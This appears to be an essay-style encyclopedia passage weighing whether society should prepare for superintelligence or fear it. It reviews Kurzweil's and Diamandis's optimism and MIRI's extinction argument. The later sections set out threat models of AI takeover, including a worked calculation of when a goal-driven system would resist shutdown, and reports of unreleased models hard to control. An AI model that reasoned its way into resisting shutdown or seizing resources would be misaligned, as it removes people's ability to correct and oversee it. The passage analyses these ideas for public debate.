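# Should society anticipate superintelligent systems rather than fear them?

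## What superintelligence, fear and preparation mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought. Most writers picture it as a computer program. Researchers have discussed the idea since the mid-twentieth century, and a wider public has argued over how to regard it since about 2014. Some technologists and philosophers think society should prepare for such systems but need not fear them. Many researchers who study existential risk answer that the danger is grave enough to justify fear, and that preparing properly may mean not building such systems for now. People on both sides often use "fear", "prepare" and "superintelligence" in different senses, so these terms need defining before the arguments can be assessed.

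### The basic terms

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. An intellect can meet this definition whatever it is made of and whether or not it is conscious. The definition does not quantify "much smarter". Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom's argument, points out that Bostrom concedes a later version is vague.

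Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not the AI is superintelligent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, trace this usage to the philanthropic researcher Holden Karnofsky and compare it with three other definitions, one of which covers only AI that falls short of superintelligence. They prefer to speak of transformation because a system could change society drastically without matching human thought. They give nuclear weapons as an example of a technology that permanently changed warfare despite having few economic uses. On their account, a transformative change is one that no motivated group could practically reverse.

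An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Defining it as the risk of extinction alone would be inadequate. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early. An existential catastrophe could also leave people alive. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagines a false utopia that looks desirable now but in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to a flourishing life.

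Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend, though people dispute whose intentions should count. A system that fails to match them is misaligned. Pueyo (2018) writes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that most alignment research tries to match a system's goals to its programmer's. Pueyo then supposes that engineers have solved this technical problem and that superintelligence arises among lightly regulated firms competing to grow. In that scenario, wages fall to what a worker needs to survive, or to nothing, and payments to shareholders disappear, so most people suffer even though the machines serve the market perfectly. Values also change over time. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) write in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that if the ancient Greeks had fixed their own values in machines that then ran the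 world, the result would look tragic today, because the Greeks accepted slavery.

### Three cases on the border

A chess program is clearly not a superintelligence, however well it plays, because it exceeds humans in one field and not in practically all of them. Bostrom ruled out Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, because it was clever in only one narrow domain and was not vastly better than the best humans even there. By 2014 Muehlhauser and Bostrom could write that computers far outperform people at chess, so only the first reason still rules out chess programs.

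A thousand AI agents, each about as able as a person and working at a hundred times human speed, would do a hundred thousand years of labour in one calendar year. Bostrom's early papers give reason to doubt that such a group would be a superintelligence. Companies and the scientific community achieve things no individual can, but he denied that they are superintelligences because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do worse than single humans in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A thousand fast agents with shared memory could hold that conversation, however, and under the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, such groups can qualify. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the book requires that the group's overall performance across many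 very general domains vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system". This is harder than outperforming the best individual, since a large research institute already beats any individual at some things.

Whether the thousand agents meet the definition depends on what more labour can achieve. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that one person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner. Some problems may not be solvable by adding either speed or workers. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called a merely faster human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after living through a thousand years. Bostrom's book calls the kind of ability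 the dog lacks "quality superintelligence", meaning the ability to do intellectual work that humans cannot in practice do at all. The agents therefore meet the definition only if the sheer quantity of competent work improves results in most fields of thought. Even if they don't meet it, they could easily be transformative AI.

A person with an implant is harder to classify. The definition does not exclude biology. Bostrom allowed for cultured brain tissue, and Vinge's possible routes to superhuman intelligence included links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. The classification depends on how well the person and device perform together. A low-capacity link that lets a stroke patient communicate restores an ability but falls far short of the threshold. Raising a few test scores is not enough either, since Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person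 with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If the implant connects its wearer to a system that does most of the thinking, the pair may be superintelligent while the wearer merely receives the answers. Calling the person superintelligent would then hide the question of who is in charge.

### From ultraintelligent machines to "don't fear"

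Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) records that Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. The argument took its familiar form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He wanted it built soon, and opened the paper with the claim that human survival "depends on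 the early construction" of such a machine. He thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2000.

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, thought that confining it would fail, and named human extinction as a possible result. He also doubted that fear would stop its development. Even if every government were in "deadly fear" of the prospect, he argued, each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

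Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to many more readers. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015) summarises the book's argument that machines could become far more intelligent than people, that the outcome is likely to be catastrophic by default, and that work on making them safe should therefore begin long before they exist. Brundage thought that many newspaper replies missed this last point because they listed the failings of AI at the time, which have little bearing on whether work on a hard problem should start early.

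Elon Musk, an admirer of science and technology who runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped bring the argument into the headlines. In a 2014 tweet recommending Bostrom's book, he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as quoted in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* that Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October that AI might be the "biggest existential threat". Headlines repeated the demon comparison but mostly left out his call for great care and some regulatory oversight, perhaps international, which appears in a longer extract published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Musk then gave $10 million for safety research, according to Brundage.

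In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He argued in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that such a machine would redesign itself at an increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held humans back. Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC he was betting on a good outcome but granted that nobody can know whether such a machine would help people, ignore them or destroy them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Hawking and Musk that month in a Time article with a title against fearing AI, a slogan that has stayed in use.

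By December 2026, AI models were working as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of the research there. The systems open to the public beat the best humans in some fields but trailed them in others, so they fell short of superintelligence as defined above. The leading laboratories also had stronger models that they had not released.

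### What it is to fear, and what it is to anticipate

"Fear" can mean an emotion, a judgement that something is dangerous, or a policy of avoiding it. These often occur together, but not always. An airline passenger may feel afraid while believing that flying is safe, and a bomb-disposal officer approaches a bomb despite judging it dangerous.

Writing about AI includes fear as an emotion, as a judgement and as avoidance. Vinge admitted to the emotion when he said he would be more comfortable contemplating the whole business from a thousand years away. Hawking's remark to the BBC was a judgement. In an essay in *Intelligent Machines*, the astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015) set that remark beside an earlier warning that advanced aliens would probably destroy humanity. He wrote that the two, taken seriously, could imply avoidance: people should neither look for such aliens nor try to build superior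 machines. Getting from the judgement to avoidance takes an extra premise, since Musk made much the same judgement as Hawking and drew from it a call for oversight.

"Anticipate" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean to expect something, look forward to it, or prepare for it. Good did all three at once, which may be why people easily confuse them. But a household that buys fire insurance prepares for a fire it neither expects nor wants. Bostrom similarly argued that superintelligence deserves serious thought even from people who see only a small chance of it coming soon, because the consequences would be so large.

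Anticipating superintelligence and fearing it are mostly compatible. People can expect something they dread, and they can hope for a machine's benefits while judging it dangerous, as patients do before risky surgery. The only real conflict is between preparing to live with superintelligence and avoiding it permanently. If the avoidance is temporary, the conflict is weaker, because people can use the delay to prepare.

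### The message from the aliens

In *Stephen Hawking*, a May 2014 article in The Independent, Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They asked readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity probably wouldn't just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on, they wrote, but this was more or less how the world was treating AI, with little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes.

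The story was meant to shame the world out of its indifference. It also separates fear from preparation, because a society that received the message could respond in four ways. In the table, "afraid" means that people judge the visit dangerous, whether or not they feel dread.

| | Afraid of the visit | Not afraid of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepares** | Studies the message, agrees on who will speak for Earth, and plans for hostile visitors | Trains interpreters and builds a landing site, as for a welcome state visit |
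| **Does not prepare** | Despairs, or quarrels over whom to blame, and does nothing useful | Leaves the lights on |

Each box in the table is a coherent position with a counterpart in the debate about AI. Musk's call for regulation is at the top left. Vinge's frightened governments, which keep racing anyway, are at the bottom left. The indifference that the four scientists complained of is at the bottom right. Kurzweil comes closest to the top right, although in his Time essay he also writes about controlling a peril. The table shows only which combinations are possible, not whether fear makes people prepare better or worse, which is a question for psychology.

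The story is misleading because the aliens are already on their way, with their aims already set, while superintelligence will arrive only if people build it. Avoiding it is therefore at least conceivable, though Vinge thought competition would defeat any attempt. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who also compare AI to extraterrestrials, stress that humans, because they will make these successors, may be able to influence what the successors want. Preparing for AI can thus include shaping its aims or delaying its arrival, as well as getting society ready for it.

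An argument that society should prepare for superintelligence is not by itself an argument against fearing it, because fear may be the reason to prepare. To conclude that society should not fear superintelligence, someone must also argue that preparation will probably succeed and so remove most of the danger, that the emotion of fear would interfere with preparing, or that avoiding superintelligence would do more harm than good. Each of these claims addresses a different sense of "fear" and needs its own evidence. The question is whether the case for preparing gives any reason not to fear.

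## The argument for preparing without fear

The best-known case for preparing without fear is Kurzweil's *Don’t fear artificial intelligence*, which Time published on 19 December 2014 in reply to Hawking and Musk. Kurzweil, who was then developing machine intelligence at Google, accepted that AI could be dangerous. He compared it with fire, which kept people warm and also burned down their villages, and argued that people had managed such technologies before. He did not set the argument out in steps, but it comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

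1. Humanity has already survived existential threats, beginning with nuclear weapons.
2. A billion or more people have AI in their hands, so no one person or group controls it.
3. Violence has declined over the centuries, and better institutions can continue the decline.
4. The guidelines that scientists drew up at Asilomar in 1975 have kept genetic engineering safe.
5. There is time to devise standards for AI before it reaches human level.
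6. People have a moral duty to realise AI's benefits while controlling its dangers.

Conclusion: society should prepare for superintelligence rather than fear it.

Kurzweil presumably meant these points to support the conclusion together, with none proving it alone. A weak premise therefore reduces that support but does not refute the conclusion.

### Past survival and falling violence

In a 2017 talk, which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil recalled being a child in the 1950s, when American schools taught pupils to shelter under their desks from a nuclear attack. He joked that the desks had worked. The pupils' survival is no evidence that desks stop nuclear blasts, and it may not be much better evidence that the danger was small.

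Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Even if the Cold War had been very likely to end in extinction, anyone alive in 2014 would still have found that humanity had survived it. People therefore cannot use that survival to judge whether the risk was high or low.

Philosophers dispute how far this reasoning goes. In an example popularized by John Leslie, a prisoner survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the other outcome, but may still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same logic, humanity's survival could be some evidence of safety, but it would be weak evidence. Kurzweil's essay came 65 years after the first Soviet atomic test. If the risk of extinction had been 1% a year, the chance of surviving those 65 years would have been about 52% (0.99 to the power of 65). Survival therefore does not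 rule out a risk of 1% a year, which over a century would add up to a 63% chance of extinction.

Accidents that fell short of extinction are more informative, because people survive to study them. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. Humanity survived the mistake because even a 15-megaton bomb destroys only a limited area. Bostrom worries that a comparable mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. "We will only get one chance," he writes in his book, a line that Business Insider's *2029* contrasts with Kurzweil's optimism.

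Kurzweil (2024) made the point better in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, ten years after the first essay. He wrote that most people around him had once thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and that humanity had found the wisdom to hold back. Restraint is better evidence than survival alone because it is something people did and might do again. But governments held back at least partly because they feared retaliation, so fear deserves some of the credit.

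The premise about violence rests on the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. In Kurzweil's summary, the rate of death in war is hundreds of times lower than it was six centuries ago. But rare, enormous disasters can still occur while the average falls, and Kurzweil acknowledged in the 2017 talk that the Second World War killed 50 million people. The trend also covers only violence between people. It is relevant to the concern of the journalist Franzen (2026), who in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* is more worried that some humans will use AI to oppress and kill others. It has little bearing on a misaligned system, which could do harm even if its makers were peaceful.

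### Wide use and dispersed power

Films about AI tend to show one or two groups fighting for control of it. Kurzweil answered that real AI was "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands", and that a child in Africa with a smartphone had better access to knowledge than the American president had 20 years earlier. This was a reasonable description of who uses AI, but people can use a technology without controlling it, just as nearly everyone uses electricity without any say in how power stations are run. Publishing software and data, which Kurzweil recommended in 2017, spreads some control, but it helps much less if companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

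By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than those they had released, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot easily check their claims about control. The gap between released and unreleased models is easier to confirm, because an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Neither company disputed the gap in its reply. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and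 Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Unreleased models also weaken an argument that Kurzweil added in 2024. He suggested that developers have a strong incentive to make each step towards superintelligence beneficial, because it has to win acceptance in the market. A model that a company uses but never sells does not need that acceptance, although the products it helps to make might.

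Even if developers released all their models, wide access to AI would not limit every existential danger. Kurzweil's own examples include a terrorist who creates a virus against which there is no defence, and if a billion people have a highly capable AI, that terrorist probably has it too. Wide access does not prevent misalignment either, because if a billion people use copies of the same few models, any flaw in those models' goals affects all of them. Wide access addresses only the danger that a few people will monopolise AI. By 2024, Kurzweil had retreated even on this point. He wrote that people should "work toward" a world in which AI's powers are broadly distributed, and he granted that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence. He was now presenting wide distribution as a hope, which does not show that the danger is already limited.

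### The Asilomar precedent

Kurzweil's main example of successful preparation is genetic engineering. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different sources, a technique called recombinant DNA. According to *Trust in Science*, they feared creating infectious DNA whose behaviour nobody could predict, and worried most about experiments with antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and cancer-causing viruses. Kurzweil began his account with the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, which led to safety guidelines. He wrote that there had been no significant problems, "accidental or intentional", in the 39 years since.

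In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that July they published a letter asking researchers to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that one goal of the moratorium was to provide time for the conference. The conference then let research resume under strict guidelines. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* quotes one of the conference's principles, that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

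The scientists at Asilomar paused because they were afraid, and they prepared during the pause. This fits badly with Kurzweil's 2017 talk, in which he called Asilomar a good model for AI and almost immediately rejected slowing AI down.

The pause lasted only about seven months, though, and according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, it covered just two types of experiment. One gave bacteria a resistance they did not already have. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. For work that joined animal DNA to plasmids, the letter asked only that researchers not undertake it lightly. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for a short, targeted halt with a purpose and a likely end, not for a general or indefinite ban.

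The safety record since 1975 is also weaker evidence for guidelines than it looks. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that some scientists had insisted from the start that the experiments posed no risk. After twenty years and millions of experiments, the overwhelming view was that they had been right. Governments had relaxed the rules as evidence came in, and by then most such experiments were unregulated. If the work was harmless, it would have had a clean record with or without guidelines, so the record does not show that guidelines can make a truly dangerous technology safe. An opponent of fear could fairly conclude that expert alarm about a new technology is sometimes mistaken. But in 1975 scientists had too little data to know who was mistaken, which was a good reason to stop and find out.

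The guidelines also don't explain why nobody has used the technology to do intentional harm. Berg writes that the three-day meeting had to concentrate on the experiments' health and environmental risks, and that critics faulted it for ignoring biological warfare. Governments dealt with biological warfare separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

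Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work as well for later disputes. In 1975 the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the issue before an entrenched opposition could form. He thought economic self-interest and clashing values often hindered agreement on newer issues such as stem cells and gene therapy. Companies competing to sell AI also have strong economic interests.

### Was the time used?

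In 2014 Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029, while the median AI practitioner thought it was several decades away. He wrote that either way, "we do have time to devise ethical standards". By December 2026, twelve of the fifteen years in his forecast had passed.

People did devise standards in those years. Kurzweil attended a second Asilomar conference in 2017, this time on AI, which produced a list of principles but no moratorium. His 2024 essay lists later measures: voluntary commitments by leading companies and an American executive order in 2023, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley in Britain that they would prioritise safe development, and the European Union's AI Act. He added that much would depend on how governments carried these out. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

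People used the time Kurzweil counted on to write rules, so the premise was literally true. But the argument needs enough time to devise standards that work, and the evidence for that is much less encouraging. Mills reports that researchers had not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

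### Diamandis asks for more time

Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE competitions, makes a more recent case against fear in *Alignment, Containment, and Fear* (Diamandis, 2026), published on 30 November. He was responding to a conversation between Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Diamandis thinks that the next 18 months will probably shape the century and that fear is the wrong state of mind for facing them. He compares society to a motorcyclist, who steers towards whatever he stares at, and argues that a society that looks only at dystopias will steer towards them.

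Much of the essay answers Harari, who said that AI laboratories are betting they can create gods and keep them as slaves. Diamandis replies that a superintelligence could have interests of its own and still support people. He borrows the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's analogy of a mother who is far more intelligent than her infant and wants only the best for it. Harari also said that abundance will come either to AI or to humanity. Diamandis answers that an AI wanting more energy would have reason to help build fusion plants, which would make energy cheaper for everyone.

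These replies show that a good outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Mothers generally care about their infants without anyone designing them to, whereas developers would have to make a superintelligence care about people. And two parties who both want a power station built may still compete for its output. When Harari doubts that humans could control a superintelligence in the long run, Diamandis concedes "Maybe" and relies on alignment instead. Yet he also writes that nobody has an agreed, independent benchmark for alignment. He reports that the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 safety index was a C+, for Anthropic, and that xAI and DeepSeek got an F. The institute has campaigned on AI risk for years and may grade strictly, but Diamandis cites its grades without objection.

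One of Diamandis's recommendations is to "pace the frontier" deliberately rather than "slam on the brakes". He favours a proposal that laboratories agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor AI well enough. If there were enough time to prepare at the current speed, nobody would need to slow down, so Diamandis is in effect conceding that there is not. Companies and governments would then have to create the time that Kurzweil took for granted.

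Second, someone who wants AI's benefits as badly as Diamandis does would delay them only if he thought the danger serious. He had already written in *Tech's Trust Problem Is a Product Problem* (August 2026) that the distrustful public "is not wrong". He therefore seems to agree that AI is dangerous, and a limit that laboratories must not cross until they meet a condition is a temporary form of avoidance. He rejects the emotion of fear. His position is coherent, but it is close to that of many people who say they are afraid. They differ from him mainly in how serious they think the danger is and how long a delay they would accept.

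### The duty to realise the benefits

Anyone who proposes delaying AI has to answer Kurzweil's last premise, that progress must continue because so much suffering remains. He said in 2017 that he was first delighted that technology might overcome poverty and disease, then alarmed at its power to destroy, before he reached this conclusion. It is a serious reason against delay, because if a cure that AI would have found in 2030 comes in 2035 instead, people will die in between.

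Kurzweil describes a duty to realise the promise of AI "while controlling the peril", which does not clearly require people to go ahead if they cannot yet control it. The duty is also a stronger objection to never building superintelligence than to building it later, because most of the benefits would still be available after a delay, while extinction would end them all. The benefits he listed in 2014, such as better diagnosis, cleaner energy and wider access to education, came from systems far short of superintelligence. A duty to keep improving such systems does not automatically include building one that exceeds people at nearly everything.

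### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if all six premises were true, they would support only the half of the conclusion that says society should prepare. Imagine a village on the slopes of a volcano. The village has survived earlier eruptions, every household farms the slopes, and the old feuds have died down. An evacuation plan worked in the next valley, there is time to widen the road, and the whole region depends on crops grown in the volcanic soil. The villagers clearly ought to prepare. But they cannot infer from these facts how bad the next eruption will be, and if geologists expect a huge one, the villagers are right to fear it.

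The words "rather than fear" therefore need a further premise, either that the danger is small or that fear does harm.

Kurzweil cannot easily claim that the danger is small, because in 2017 he called the downsides of these technologies "existential" and expected "difficult episodes", although he was optimistic that humanity would make it through. If he argued instead that preparation will make the danger small, that would be a reason to prepare, but the danger would not be any smaller until the preparations were finished.

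Others do say that the danger is small. Pinker, in his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, natural selection gave some primates a drive to dominate, and an intelligent machine need not share it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues instead that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough. If Newport is right, there is little reason to fear superintelligence but also little reason to prepare for it, so his view cannot complete Kurzweil's argument. Pinker's can, because it allows that superintelligence may come. However, if intelligence does not determine what a system wants, the system might want something harmful as easily as something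 benign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the harmful case is far more likely, and in *The Problem* (2024) it predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

What counts as a small risk also matters. Franzen was writing partly in response to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, who had put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who thought this figure ten times too high would still put the chance at about 1%, and few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

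The other possible premise is Diamandis's claim that fear shuts down the long-term thinking and cooperation that people most need. This claim needs evidence from psychology. Even if it is true, it counts only against feeling afraid, not against judging the danger grave or deciding to stop building these systems.

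## The argument that superintelligence would be fatal by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case that superintelligence is extremely dangerous. Their 2025 book argues for the claim in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they mean literally. MIRI makes the same case more briefly in *The Problem*.

The argument has four steps. AI's capabilities will not stop at the human level. Systems more capable than people will pursue goals very persistently. Present methods will give those systems goals that nobody intended. A superintelligence with such goals will then kill everyone, either because people are in its way or as a side effect of putting the planet to other uses. MIRI predicts this outcome "by default", meaning that it will happen if companies build superintelligence with anything like today's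 methods and governments let them. It thinks safe designs are possible in principle but could take several generations of researchers to find.

Critics have disputed every step of the argument. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considered its case unsettled.

### Two theses about goals

The argument rests on two more general claims, which Bostrom gave their usual names in 2012. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, Stockfish, the strongest chess program, plays to win, but a programmer could reverse its objective so that it tried to get itself checkmated. It would need just as much skill to do this against an opponent with the same aim. The exceptions to the thesis are odd cases, such as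 a system whose goal is to become stupid.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent system could have bad goals, not that it is likely to. It undermines the comforting inference that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that anyone who fully understands a moral truth must feel moved by it. MIRI replies that a system can answer an ethics test correctly without having human values, just as a person can.

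The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most final goals give a system reason to pursue the same few intermediate ones, including staying in operation, keeping its present goals and gaining resources. For example, a system with a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running, and a 20% chance if someone switches it off, improves its chances by 70 percentage points by avoiding shutdown. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, even if it has no fear of death.

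The risk of failure can still outweigh a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose people will undo this system's work if it resists and fails, leaving it with only a 10% chance of achieving its goal. Resisting is then better than complying only if the attempt has more than a 12.5% chance of success. A system with this goal would therefore comply if weak and resist if strong, which is why MIRI puts little trust in the good behaviour of weak systems.

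Pinker has objected since at least 2015 that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. Commenters on the Alignment Forum, in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, quoted him as mocking the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and replied that he seemed not to know the two theses. The reply is fair, because nobody at MIRI thinks that machines will inherit the temperament of male primates. The chess engine Stockfish captures pieces because having more of them helps it win, and it needs no hostility to do so. Pinker and MIRI agree that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals. They disagree about whether a system with some goal other than power would still seek power as a means to it, and the evolutionary origin of human ambition has little bearing on that question.

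### Beyond the human level

MIRI gives several reasons to expect AI to pass the human level soon after reaching it. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas a company can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human in three days, starting from scratch and without studying human games. AI can also do the research that improves AI, which could produce an intelligence explosion.

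MIRI's essay exaggerates when it claims that AI vastly outstrips people as soon as it can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a critic pointed out that this was false for chess, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in photographs, and someone defending the essay agreed that the sentence was hyperbole. This step of the argument doesn't need the claim, because it requires only that the best humans are far from the limit of what is possible. But the exaggeration matters later in the argument, because a world that has lived with human-level AI for several years is better placed to deal with superintelligence.

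Pinker doubts that "the human level" is a point on a scale, and this became a main subject of his exchange with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged him to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people who worry about AI paranoid and preposterous. Six days later, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He compared the challenge to a duel, said he would fire his pistol into the ground, and described formal debates as a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but maintained that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material.

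Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans and then to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he argued, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent again, and at some point one will exceed people. The improvement must level off eventually, but nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level. He added that intelligence behaves somewhat like a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and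 researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. The AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

Alexander also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids.

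Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI will surpass people in most fields. A run of failed predictions is a good reason not to rely on Pinker's theory of intelligence for the next one, though it does not refute the theory. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard written in the novelist's voice, sides with Pinker and asks, "Smarter at what?" A system that was superhuman at research, engineering, planning and persuasion would be dangerous enough for the extinction argument, even if it was mediocre at other things, such as writing novels.

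Pinker's point about observation and experiment is stronger, because a system that thinks faster still has to wait for cells to grow and metal to cool. MIRI accepts this, noting that a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. But MIRI expects a fast thinker to need fewer tests, as designers of space probes do when they plan carefully and run simulations. Pinker and MIRI disagree about how much delay these bottlenecks would cause.

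Newport objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models will not be enough. The first claim is true, but people can build things they do not understand. In an interview that MIRI quotes, Hinton explains that engineers designed only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution", and that they don't really understand how the resulting networks do things. Nobody knew how to write a program that could solve the Navier–Stokes problem either, but developers trained one that did. MIRI considers this ability to build systems without understanding them a large part of the danger.

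The second half of Newport's objection is a forecast, and the results of 2026 count against a confident version of it. They do not settle the matter, because a computer can check a proof but cannot quickly check a business strategy or a military plan, and skill at proofs may not carry over fully to strategy and planning. Many people in AI expect it to automate most AI research within a few years, then quickly produce superintelligence, then transform the world very soon afterwards. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) notes that each of these claims combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, so someone can accept the direction and still doubt the speed.

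If Newport is right only about the speed, the extinction argument still applies, but it is weaker. MIRI's prediction is about superintelligence built with roughly today's methods. Methods could be much better by 2060 than by 2030, but only if people work on improving them in the meantime.

### Systems that pursue goals

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome. The system need not have feelings or desires. The chess engine Stockfish behaves this way within a game. If its opponent blocks one plan, it finds another, and it never lets up. According to MIRI, long tasks in the real world require the same qualities, because something always goes wrong and the system must be both able to get round obstacles and disposed to keep trying. Customers want systems that finish long tasks, so companies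 build systems with these qualities. MIRI observes that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that did more planning than earlier ones, was also more tenacious.

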